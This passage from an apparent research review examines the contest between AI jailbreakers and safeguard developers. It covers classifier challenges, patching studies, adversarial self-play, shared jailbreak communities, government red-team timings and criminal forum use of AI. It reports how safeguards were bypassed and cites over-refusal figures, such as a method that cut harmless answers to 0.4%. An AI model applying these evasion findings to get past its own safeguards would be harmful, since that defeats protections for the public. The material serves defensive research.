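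In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past an AI model's safeguards and obtain answers to eight questions. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak.

The company paid the four winners a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time. It announced the first cash prizes two days into the challenge, so the late successes may be due to the money as well as the extra time.

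Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than real misuse. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a would-be poisoner would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally watch for suspicious users and patch the weaknesses they found. The first reason is convincing for chemical weapons but less so for cybercrime, since someone who asks for malicious code can often run it to check whether it works.

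Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, objected to making universal jailbreaks the target. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose universal jailbreaks because a beginner making a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. That standard is sensible for weapons, but a fraudster who needs one good letter can use a much narrower jailbreak.

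### The second generation of classifiers

Further testing exposed two classes of attack that the old system handled badly, partly because one filter checked the request and another checked the answer without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried filters that checked both together, then looked for ways to reduce the compute they needed. Testers attacked four systems. The table shows the number of serious jailbreaks, meaning those that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

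| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Queries by testers | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, with separate filters for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter if it triggers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

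The rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks fell from about 19 per million queries to about five. The counts are small, though, so the drop could be due to chance. If the final system had been as weak as the old one, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

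Fewer attempts succeeded against the newer systems, but the successful ones did not take steadily longer. The four universal jailbreaks of the old system took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own reports. The only universal jailbreak of the single combined filter took 100 hours, but the one serious jailbreak of the final system took 30, so a good attacker could still make substantial progress within a working week.

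No tester in the company's programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some for the version that runs a lightweight check before a stronger one, using automated tools and substantial effort. A programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists, even when the testers are skilled and well paid.

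A jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Two attacks of the kind that beat the old system cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. The earlier finding that jailbroken models keep their abilities came from tests that used the best of ten ways of prompting. An attacker who uses the first jailbreak that works may get worse answers than one who tries several and picks the best.

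### Quick patching

Anthropic's contests left the safeguards unchanged while people attacked them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) examined how much a developer could achieve by patching as soon as it saw an attack. The researchers tested six known jailbreak strategies on three models. They gave the defender one successful example of each strategy and had another AI model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example. The defender then used the imitations to improve its filter.

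Retraining the filter worked best. It cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on variants that the defender had not seen. Averaged over both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the filter trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it trained with the full set of imitations. The researchers adjusted the filter so that it refused about as many harmless requests as before.

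A second method used rules that blocked particular patterns of text. It did almost as well as retraining against the same strategies but much worse against the variants, as critics of "bandaid" patches would predict. Evidently, a quick patch can also cover variants if the defender generalises from the example first.

The unseen variants all belonged to the six strategies that the defender already knew. The experiment therefore shows that a patch can cover a family of attacks, but it doesn't test the patch on a new family. No one attacked the patched filter knowing how it worked, either, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who understood the method might find ways around it.

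A later paper, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), addresses the first gap. It reports on a filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. Between April and June 2026, the company identified 15 new threats getting past the filter, some of them new disguises for familiar requests and others new kinds of harmful content. An automated system dealt with 14 of them by writing training examples and retraining the filter. Each patch took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours.

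The researchers tested every version of the filter on six of the threats. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. On the last threat to be patched, the filter scored 58 at the start and only 69 after five patches for other threats. The patch for that threat raised the score to 97. On another threat, the score went from 22 to 25 after the first patch, which was for a different threat, and then to 99 after the patch for that threat.

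Older patches kept working as Sangfor added new ones, so the filter accumulated protection, but each patch gave little protection against the next kind of attack. In the calculation from the previous section, faster patching shortens L, the life of each jailbreak, but does little to lengthen D, the search for the next one.

Even the gain in L may be smaller than it looks, because the 16 to 24 hours are counted from when staff confirm a threat. As a hypothetical example, if a jailbreak circulated for three weeks before anyone noticed it, cutting the patching time from 65 hours to 20 would reduce the total time it works by only 8%.

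Detecting a new attack can be the hard part of adapting to it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for unusual inputs and retrains itself on them. It typically adapts after two update steps, though complex attacks took as many as 38. When Ming and colleagues tried this approach on their six threats, it never responded to two of them because the harmful requests looked like ordinary text.

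In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic that safeguards can keep up with attacks. They found that detectors trained only once eventually fail as attacks change, which supports the prediction that an unchanged safeguard loses its effect. But they also found that universal jailbreaks change slowly enough for a detector to keep pace if it continually retrains on new traffic.

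### Attackers and defenders that train together

Developers can patch a weakness only after someone finds it. Some researchers try to find weaknesses earlier by training an AI attacker and an AI defender against each other, so that both improve before any outsider attacks. This training is also the closest thing to an arms race that can be run from start to finish in a laboratory.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both attacker and defender. As attacker, it disguised harmful requests and made harmless ones look suspicious. As defender, it lost points for answering the disguised requests or refusing the harmless ones. Another AI model did the scoring.

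An attacker trained for comparison against a defender that never changed used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. When the defender kept adapting, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks. This variety gives the defender more to learn from. Outside the laboratory, the same result would partly count against Ekblom's advice to upgrade quickly, because a defence that keeps changing may push offenders to become more inventive. Human offenders can also give up, which the AI attacker could not do.

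Liu and colleagues trained one defender jointly with an attacker and another on a fixed set of attacks. The second defender soon became almost perfect against those attacks, but did worse than the jointly trained defender on other tests. During the joint training, the defender improved steadily while the attacker's success declined, and Liu and colleagues do not report any cycling between the two sides.

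When the researchers tested the trained models against three outside automated attack programs, only part of the improvement carried over. For a mid-sized model, one program's success rate fell only from 88% to 80%. For the largest model, the other two programs' success rates fell from 22% to 11% and from 17% to 11%. So a defender could do well against the attacker it faced in training while a newcomer with different methods still got through.

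Liu and colleagues also prove that if the training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender will answer every possible prompt safely. This guarantee is much weaker than a perfect filter, so it doesn't contradict the proofs that no such filter can exist. An answer counts as safe if the model that scores the answers classifies it as safe. The proof also relies on the defender always being able to refuse, and a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. In practice, the training stopped well short of equilibrium, since the largest model still gave harmful answers to 37% of the prompts in one difficult set, down from 74%.

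Qi and colleagues used the same general approach to train a separate filter. It caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks, more than any other filter they tested. But the benchmarks are fixed collections, so they don't test the filter against someone trying to beat it.

### What stricter safeguards cost

Any developer can stop jailbreaks by making a model refuse everything, so a jailbreak success rate means little without the over-refusal rate. In an extreme example from Liu and colleagues, a rival training method called LLM-LAT made one model almost perfectly resistant to harmful requests but cut the share of harmless requests it answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. Their own method slightly raised that share.

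The other main drawback of filters is the computing power they use, because they have to process every conversation. Anthropic's first usable classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The final 2026 system costs 3.5% as much as its predecessor. If the predecessor added 23.7%, the new filters add less than 1% to the model's running cost.

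Most of the saving in compute comes from running the stronger filter on only about 5.5% of traffic. A detector called a probe, which needs very little compute, selects that traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity as it writes. The main theorem of Ball and colleagues assumes a filter without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't cover this system. This suggests that the assumption matters in practice, though it doesn't make the system unbeatable.

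Between January 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic's filters came to need much less computing power and apparently became harder to beat, without refusing many more harmless requests. That is the opposite of escalation, but the evidence is only one company's account of one round, and it covers a narrow group of topics. Few ordinary users ask about nerve agents, so a filter can block such questions without annoying many people.

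Safeguards interfere more with legitimate use when legitimate and criminal requests look alike. When Anthropic extended its safeguards to cybersecurity and most of biology for Fable 5, they triggered in just under 5% of sessions. The 2026 system refused 0.05% of queries, and the gap is far too large to come only from counting sessions instead of queries. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with prompt injections. Many of the successful ones looked so innocent that a filter could not catch them without blocking a lot of ordinary text.

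### How much help fraudsters get

The experiments so far test whether an attacker can get a forbidden answer. Mai and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute asked how useful the answers would be to someone planning a romance scam, an impersonation of a chief executive, or identity theft. They put fixed sequences of 12 questions to 14 models, which produced 20,088 graded exchanges. Police and policy experts helped write the grading scale, which runs from 1 for a refusal to 6 for a tool that could carry out a task almost by itself.

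Overall, 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2 for practical use, meaning that the model refused or gave only general information. Another 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. For the two models whose safeguards other people had removed, that share was 22.5%.

The safeguards therefore seem to make a large difference, although the models compared also differed in other ways. The two unrestricted models were small and came from different developers than many of the others. More than three-quarters of their answers still fell short of ready-to-use material, but a stronger model without safeguards might help much more. The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025, so the low overall figure is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do for a fraudster.

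Adding an innocent explanation to the questions raised scores for practical use by 0.86 points on average. General-purpose jailbreaks placed in the model's system prompt, including publicly available ones, had almost no effect. Developers may have already patched them, which would fit forum users' complaints that jailbreaks soon stop working.

The innocent explanation mattered most for identity theft, where the questions were more technical. Models nearly always refused these questions when the criminal purpose was explicit, but helped more when the user claimed to be doing security research. The stated purpose mattered less for the other two frauds. Persuading a stranger to trust you is not obviously criminal, so a safeguard has fewer signs of crime to detect.

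Mai and colleagues deliberately tested only low-effort methods, and expect that skilled attackers would get more out of the models. For fraud this may be the more informative test, because a petty fraudster is unlikely to spend 30 hours on a jailbreak. But the researchers relied on experts' judgement of what an ordinary search engine would turn up, with no comparison group of people using one, so the study can't show how much time or money the models would save a criminal.

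### From contestants to offenders

A laboratory contest is good for proving that a weakness exists, because one working attack is enough, no matter who found it or why. It can also show whether a defence generalises, provided the attackers use methods the defender hasn't seen, and it can rank several defences if the same kinds of people attack all of them.

Contests to break safeguards are a poor guide to what offenders will do. Contestants know which questions count, get quick feedback and may win thousands of dollars for an answer they never intend to use. An offender has to decide that the search is worth the time, find a weakness without this help, and then commit a profitable crime.

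Contests can underestimate offenders too. The 339 participants spent 3,700 hours testing, an average of about 11 hours each, but the universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's old system took 27 hours on average. Most participants probably stopped long before they would have succeeded. A state agency could keep a small team at work for months, which is a different kind of effort from several hundred people trying for a week, and it would have no reason to report what it found.

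A $15,000 prize for a chemical weapons jailbreak shows what it takes to interest professional testers, but not what the jailbreak would be worth to criminals. It could be worth nothing to most of them and a great deal to a very few.

### Whether a broken safeguard has failed

Researchers disagree about what these breaks mean. *The Attacker Moves Second* applies the usual standard of computer security, under which a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works and has plenty of resources. By that standard, a defence that a cluster of computers can break in a day offers no real security. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* warns that attackers will very easily sidestep each new patch unless developers design models for security from the start, much as Ekblom preferred built-in security to retrofits.

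Anthropic judges its classifiers by how much they increase the effort needed to find a jailbreak. By this standard, a public challenge that ends with one universal jailbreak after 3,700 hours is a respectable result, though it would count as a failure under a stricter standard that allows no universal jailbreaks.

The two camps disagree less about the evidence than it seems. Nasr and colleagues set aside how hard each defence was to break, and they accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Their results discredit the claim that almost no attack succeeds, but not the claim that attacks have become harder to carry out, which is what matters for most crime.

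Making jailbreaks harder to find protects the public less, however, when people can share them. If an expert spends 30 hours finding a jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the search has taken less than two minutes per user. The difficulty of the search protects the public only if the finder keeps the jailbreak private or the developer patches it before many people have used it. Developers who rely on that difficulty therefore also need to detect and patch jailbreaks quickly.

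The answer also depends on how much harm the misuse could do. Peng and colleagues point out that quick patching suits misuse in which each failure does limited damage, because the developer has time to respond. A few successful scams before a patch are bad but tolerable. But if a handful of answers could help someone kill thousands of people, the stricter standard is the better guide, and a high average cost per jailbreak should not reassure a developer much.

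Safeguards that take experts many hours to break may not stay that secure. People still outdid automated search in the 2025 contest, but the experts who beat one of Anthropic's newer systems already relied partly on automated tools. If AI agents learn to do 30 hours of an expert's work for a few dollars, the same safeguards will offer much less protection.

None of these experiments tests the whole argument from cost. Anthropic did not patch its system during the public challenge, though people kept attacking it, and the attackers in Peng and colleagues' experiment did not respond to patches. A more informative experiment would let the developer patch after every successful attack, let the same attackers continue, and record how many hours or dollars each new jailbreak took. The defender would be gaining ground if the amount rose from round to round, and the two sides would be in the Red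 Queen's race if it stayed flat.

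## What has been observed in deployed models

In most of those experiments, one side did not change. On a public service, developers and users both keep changing what they do, so researchers have to reconstruct the arms race from posts in which users share jailbreaks and from reports by developers and official testers on how hard each new model was to break.

### A year of public jailbreaks

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts (the texts that users give to a model) that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The 14 sources included three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, and websites where users trade prompts. The researchers counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who shared them had labelled them that way.

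Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and on average only two accounts shared them, over 42 days. The larger families lasted 208 days on average and spread through 24 accounts and seven sources. The researchers suggest that users copy and vary jailbreaks that work, while the rest soon disappear, a process Ekblom calls selection. Their tests only weakly support this. Jailbreaks from the large families succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 64% for a sample from the small families, so effectiveness explains little about which ones spread.

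New families of jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another not to post it publicly in case the developers noticed. From September 2023, the websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks. Some users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model as a ready-made service, much as sellers of cloning software had done for phone fraud.

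The jailbreaks also grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated models. This pattern resembles escalation, although the correlation between length and success was 0.16 and not statistically significant.

To measure how often the jailbreaks worked, the researchers put 390 forbidden questions to six models. Five jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked for that whole period.

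The average success rates also overstate what the jailbreaks achieved. The forbidden questions included requests for legal and financial advice, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the whole set without any jailbreak. The results for fraud are more informative because GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 1% of those questions when asked directly. It answered 63% with a typical jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

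Jailbreaks written for ChatGPT also worked on other companies' models. The best succeeded at least 91% of the time on each of the four other models tested. Ekblom's comparison with single-crop fields therefore applied across much of the industry in 2023, as well as to the users of any one product.

### Who invented and who copied

Ekblom's account implies that a few people invent jailbreaks and many copy them. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, and 79% of them did so only once. The people behind 28 of the accounts refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The most active user shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted their methods from GPT-3.5 to newer models. These 28 users look like the skilled pioneers Ekblom described.

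But the 28 accounts shared only about 250 jailbreaks, or 18% of the total, while people who posted once may have supplied as much as 45%. Of the 129 jailbreaks sampled from small families, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time. It seems that quite a few people in 2023 could write a working jailbreak without belonging to a dedicated group.

An account that posts a jailbreak may not have invented it, and most people who copy a jailbreak probably never post anything. Sorting jailbreaks by wording can also split one idea into several families if people express it differently. The data show that people copied and varied popular jailbreaks for months, as Ekblom would expect, but they don't show how few people had the original ideas.

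Whether experts invent most jailbreaks may also have changed since. When a jailbreak takes an evening of tinkering, there is little reason to expect experts to do most of the inventing. If it takes days of specialist work, far fewer people can do it, and everyone else has to copy them or give up.

### Old jailbreaks on newer versions

Retesting old jailbreaks on newer models is the most direct way to measure how long jailbreaks keep working. Shen and colleagues did this with three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The table shows the share of forbidden questions each version answered.

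| Version | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best | Small families, average | Small families, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The jailbreaks lost their effect in one step. If the average for the large families had decayed steadily from March to November, its half-life would have been about three months, and the June version would have answered about 31% of the questions, but it answered 67%. The formula for saving jailbreaks assumes a constant half-life, which would have been badly wrong here because the jailbreaks' usefulness to an attacker depended on the date of the next effective update.

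Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard to the November version of its model that recognised old jailbreaks. The share of questions the model answered without a jailbreak hardly changed, so OpenAI had not made it stricter about the questions themselves. The November version also refused harmless questions, such as simple sums, when an old jailbreak came with them.

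That safeguard was easy to get around. Small changes to the wording raised the best jailbreak's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%, and attackers typically needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on the original. The update ended the life of the old jailbreaks (L), but finding a replacement (D) still took very little time for anyone willing to edit the text. The update was a bigger obstacle for people who could only paste in jailbreaks that others had written.

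Three jailbreaks from the small families still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November. They may have kept working because few people used them and OpenAI never noticed them, but three cases are too few to rule out luck.

The researchers also suggest that patching may explain why the oldest large family of jailbreaks stopped spreading in October 2023. The timing fits poorly with their results, in which the jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March and did not fail until November. OpenAI may have changed the ChatGPT website before it changed the versions that the researchers tested, or users may have moved on to newer jailbreaks.

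These results cover one model over eight months, when safeguards were much simpler than they are now. Mai and colleagues' results suggest that public jailbreaks still stop working over time, but their study did not track the same jailbreaks across versions, so it does not estimate how quickly this happens.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since November 2023, partly by posing as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025 and compares two released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model. On the second, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute does not name the models.

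The 40-fold increase combines two kinds of improvement. On the first model, the expert used a weakness that was already public, which Ekblom would call a design failure. On the second, the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. Part of the increase therefore came from fixing that known weakness, which a developer can do only once. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, especially if they came from different developers.

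AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as an unprotected model of similar ability would have. Finding one can take a specialist seven hours, or one day's work, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

Safeguards vary widely between developers. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some of the latest models AISI tested, while other models took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The same model could be well defended against biological misuse but much less so against other kinds of misuse, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. An attacker who can choose between models can look for the least protected one that is capable enough for the job, so the best-defended model is a poor measure of how well the public is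 protected.

The institute thinks these differences depend mostly on how much effort developers put into safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Greater ability may make a model harder to protect if it can interpret disguised requests that a weaker filter can't. Ball and colleagues' theorem depends on the same kind of gap in ability between model and filter.

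UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in December, shows how much more cybersecurity safeguards now have to block. The testers ran both models with these safeguards off, so the results do not add to the search times above. Both models solved the institute's hardest simulated network to date, which had no deliberately planted way in. In the earlier report, models still struggled with the second and third of nine stages in another simulated network.

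### System cards and bounties in 2026

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by its launch, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that somebody will probably find one eventually, and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks.

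The bounty alone is weak evidence of progress. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If Fable 5 had been no harder to break than that older system, and discoveries came at random, a 1,000-hour bounty would still have found none about three times in four. The thousands of hours of testing in total are better evidence, but the UK institute's quick progress suggests that skilled testers can achieve much more in an hour than most volunteers.

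"Critical" is the top level of the company's draft severity scale, so the absence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1 does not rule out less serious ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 shows that a developer can loosen some safeguards and tighten others in one release. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 often blocked. Most of the help the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 in June was of this kind, so much of the behaviour that led to Fable 5's withdrawal was permitted less than three months later. But Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for other cybersecurity requests because the new model was more capable.

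The model beneath the filters had become slightly less cautious in some respects. Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. A product can therefore become harder to misuse while one of its layers of protection weakens.

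When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it kept the division between the public and restricted versions and expanded the programmes through which biomedical research and cybersecurity organisations can apply for Mythos. Approving an organisation removes a legitimate user's reason to get round the filters, but it also creates more accounts that a criminal could steal or borrow.

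Models are also becoming more capable, so a jailbreak would give an attacker more help even if safeguards stayed equally hard to break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an exercise in which teams with scientific expertise worked with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an exercise with the smaller Opus 5.5. The teams' work still had serious flaws, and no report in one part of the exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

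OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates static jailbreak tests from tests that run over several turns of a conversation. Static tests can show whether old weaknesses have returned, but a high score may only mean that the developer has trained the model on similar attacks, as Nasr and colleagues found with many published defences. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, also includes threat modelling, an analysis of who might misuse a model and how. This is closer to what a criminologist would ask, but it describes the offenders a developer expects, who may differ from the people who actually misuse the model.

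A score on a fixed set of jailbreaks can't be converted into hours of expert work or a level of severity. Until developers agree on common tests, their system cards are better for comparing one company's models with each other than for comparing companies.

### How far a patch reaches

British drivers took about a decade to replace most of the cars that had no steering lock. On the day the government's order arrived, Anthropic announced that it was disabling Fable 5, which it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Every user had the new filter as soon as the model returned.

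Developers also release new versions quickly. Twelve weeks after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1, and it released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that. OpenAI published its cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 eleven weeks apart. An attacker who spends months on a jailbreak may finish it after the target model has changed, although the new version may still have the old weakness.

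Developers sometimes keep old versions available, presumably for customers whose software depends on them. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks from December 2023 on the March version of GPT-3.5, so OpenAI was still offering that version at least nine months after its release. The jailbreaks that the November update had stopped still worked on it. Older, more vulnerable versions of hosted models can therefore remain in use, but the developer can withdraw them whenever it chooses.

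Some weaknesses cannot be fixed quickly, and a developer's ability to distribute fixes instantly doesn't help until a fix exists. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for such weaknesses by letting assessors raise a jailbreak's score if it exploits a fundamental ability that would take a long time to patch.

A patch also changes only the developer's own models. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could match Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. People could therefore still use those models to do the work that the new filter blocked, so the patch can't have prevented much harm.

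### Models that nobody can patch

Developers cannot patch the copies of an open-weight model that people already have. Experts at UK AISI broke such models much faster than well-defended hosted ones, though some poorly defended hosted models were about as easy to break. The institute saw only limited progress in protecting open-weight models, even in academic research.

Some early models hardly needed jailbreaking. Dolly, an open-weight model from 2023 that allowed commercial use, answered 86% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions without a jailbreak. Dolly was weak by today's standards, so this mattered less than it would in a model released now.

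Developers can update a hosted model's safeguards as new jailbreaks appear, but an open-weight model has to be released with safeguards good enough for its whole useful life, which is a far harder standard.

A downloaded model may even become more useful over time, although its files stay the same. AISI found that scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and break a task into steps, could greatly improve a model's performance after release. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised average success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40% compared with the same models using basic scaffolds. In another test, a better scaffold matched a previous level of performance on cybersecurity tasks using about 13% as much text. Not all of these gains came from open-weight models, but anyone can build new software around a model they have downloaded. The earlier assumption that a downloaded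 copy never improves, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting, is therefore slightly too strong.

The most promising protection is for developers to remove certain harmful material before training, because the model may then never learn the ability that a jailbreak would unlock. AISI describes early evidence that this can work while keeping useful abilities, but considers it unclear how precise or effective the method can be. The method is also unlikely to help much with fraud, because writing a persuasive letter to defraud a pensioner takes the same skills as writing any other persuasive letter.

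Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on hosted models remain useful. AISI, using external data, estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a criminal who can't get past a hosted model's safeguards can get much the same ability from an open model several months later. Criminals then have less reason to attack the hosted model's safeguards, even if those still work.

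The institute calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can find and fix the weaknesses that a new ability exposes. Whether a few months is enough depends on the crime, because a software company can often repair a flaw in that time, but nobody can make a population resistant to scams that quickly.

### Gaps in the evidence

Public jailbreaks are not a random sample of all jailbreaks. Researchers find only those that people chose to post, in places where the researchers thought to look. The best ones may be missing because their owners keep them private so that they continue to work. One of the websites that Shen and colleagues used also stopped updating in May 2023, so a jailbreak that seems to have died out may still be in use.

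Official testers are more systematic, but they mostly test for misuse that worries governments. AISI's search times are for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or something similar, though Anthropic says that other filters cover some of the excluded subjects. Good results for weapons or hacking are therefore weak evidence of protection against the offences that people are most likely to suffer.

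Developers decide which results to publish, and a company selling a model has an obvious reason to prefer reporting "no universal jailbreak" to listing narrow jailbreaks. The term "universal jailbreak" also has no settled meaning. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic and its partners are trying to agree on a standard definition.

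Claims by outsiders can be unreliable as well. Kovacs describes in SecurityWeek a researcher who published what appeared to be forbidden answers from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. When Fable 5's filters block a request, an older model answers it, so a tester could mistake that model's answer for a successful jailbreak. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, using records that outsiders can't inspect.

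Each new version changes the model, its filters and the list of what it may do, all at once. If a jailbreak stops working, the developer may have patched it, or retraining may have broken it by accident. If it starts working again, the developer may have decided that the behaviour is acceptable. Researchers could separate these causes by testing the same jailbreaks on the old model with the new filters and on the new model with the old ones, but only the developer has every combination of model and filters.

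## What criminal forums, markets and crime counts show

Testers can measure how long an expert needs to break a safeguard, but a criminal may give up sooner, pay someone else for access or manage without AI. The best public evidence on these choices comes from forums where people swap criminal methods and advertise services. Hughes and colleagues conducted the most extensive study of AI on these forums.

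### Cybercrime as a small business

Hughes and colleagues apply evolutionary economics to criminal start-ups. In this theory, firms try out new technology in small niches, most attempts fail, and other firms copy the few that succeed. This resembles Ekblom's account of variation and selection, except that here a criminal method has to make money as well as get past a defence.

Criminal start-ups have a harder time than legal ones because they have no outside investors and no protection from predatory rivals, and the police arrest some of their founders. The study also assumes that information spreads poorly among criminals, while Ekblom worries that their methods spread easily. Both can be right, because criminals can easily copy a finished script but not the knowledge of how to run a profitable fraud.

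The study uses a six-stage path that the security engineer Ross Anderson and colleagues developed for criminal uses of technology. Spam websites, which people fill with cheap text to earn money from advertising, can illustrate the stages:

1. The preconditions are in place, such as a cheap chatbot that writes passable articles.
2. Newcomers overcome the barriers to entry, such as learning to build a website.
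3. Someone finds a route to scale, such as running hundreds of sites at once.
4. Bottlenecks slow growth, such as the editing that keeps search engines from demoting the sites.
5. Defenders are absent or can't keep up.
6. Saturation limits growth, because the sites compete for the same readers and advertisers.

A safeguard on an AI model can raise barriers to entry or create a bottleneck. It can prevent a lot of harm without stopping every misuse, as long as it keeps misuse too slow or unreliable to grow into a business.

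Hughes and colleagues describe two extremes that AI might lead to. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a science fiction series, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal gang for a single buyer. In "vibercrime", criminals use AI to write code and handle routine tasks, but their businesses stay much the same.

### How the forum study worked

The posts come from CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre maintains. The researchers searched it for terms related to AI and kept the threads that began in or after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. This left 97,895 threads up to December 2025.

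Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely. They drew 300 at random from across the forums and years and another 300 from across the topics. An AI model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding or hacking. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The random samples were essential because the threads that the AI model picked left out more common uses of AI. Those threads were longer and more detailed, but on their own they would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. A security company that searches forums for striking examples of AI crime risks the same distortion.

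The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and read a further sample of 575. The AI model had picked 548 of those, so going by the researchers' own warning, their account of 2026 probably overrepresents coding.

### Who gained from AI

Beginners gained little from the criminal chatbots they asked for, and Hughes and colleagues found far more speculation about these tools than reports of results. People who tried the chatbots complained that the code didn't work unless an expert guided and corrected it. Beginners also needed AI less because the forums already offered ready-made scripts that worked. Chatbots are also a poor substitute for the company of other hackers, which many beginners wanted as much as the knowledge.

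Skilled users saved time on ordinary programming, much as they did in their legitimate jobs. In posts up to the end of 2025, the researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability or make malware meaningfully better. From January 2026, forum users adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, but again mostly for the generic software that any business needs. Many finished a project, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

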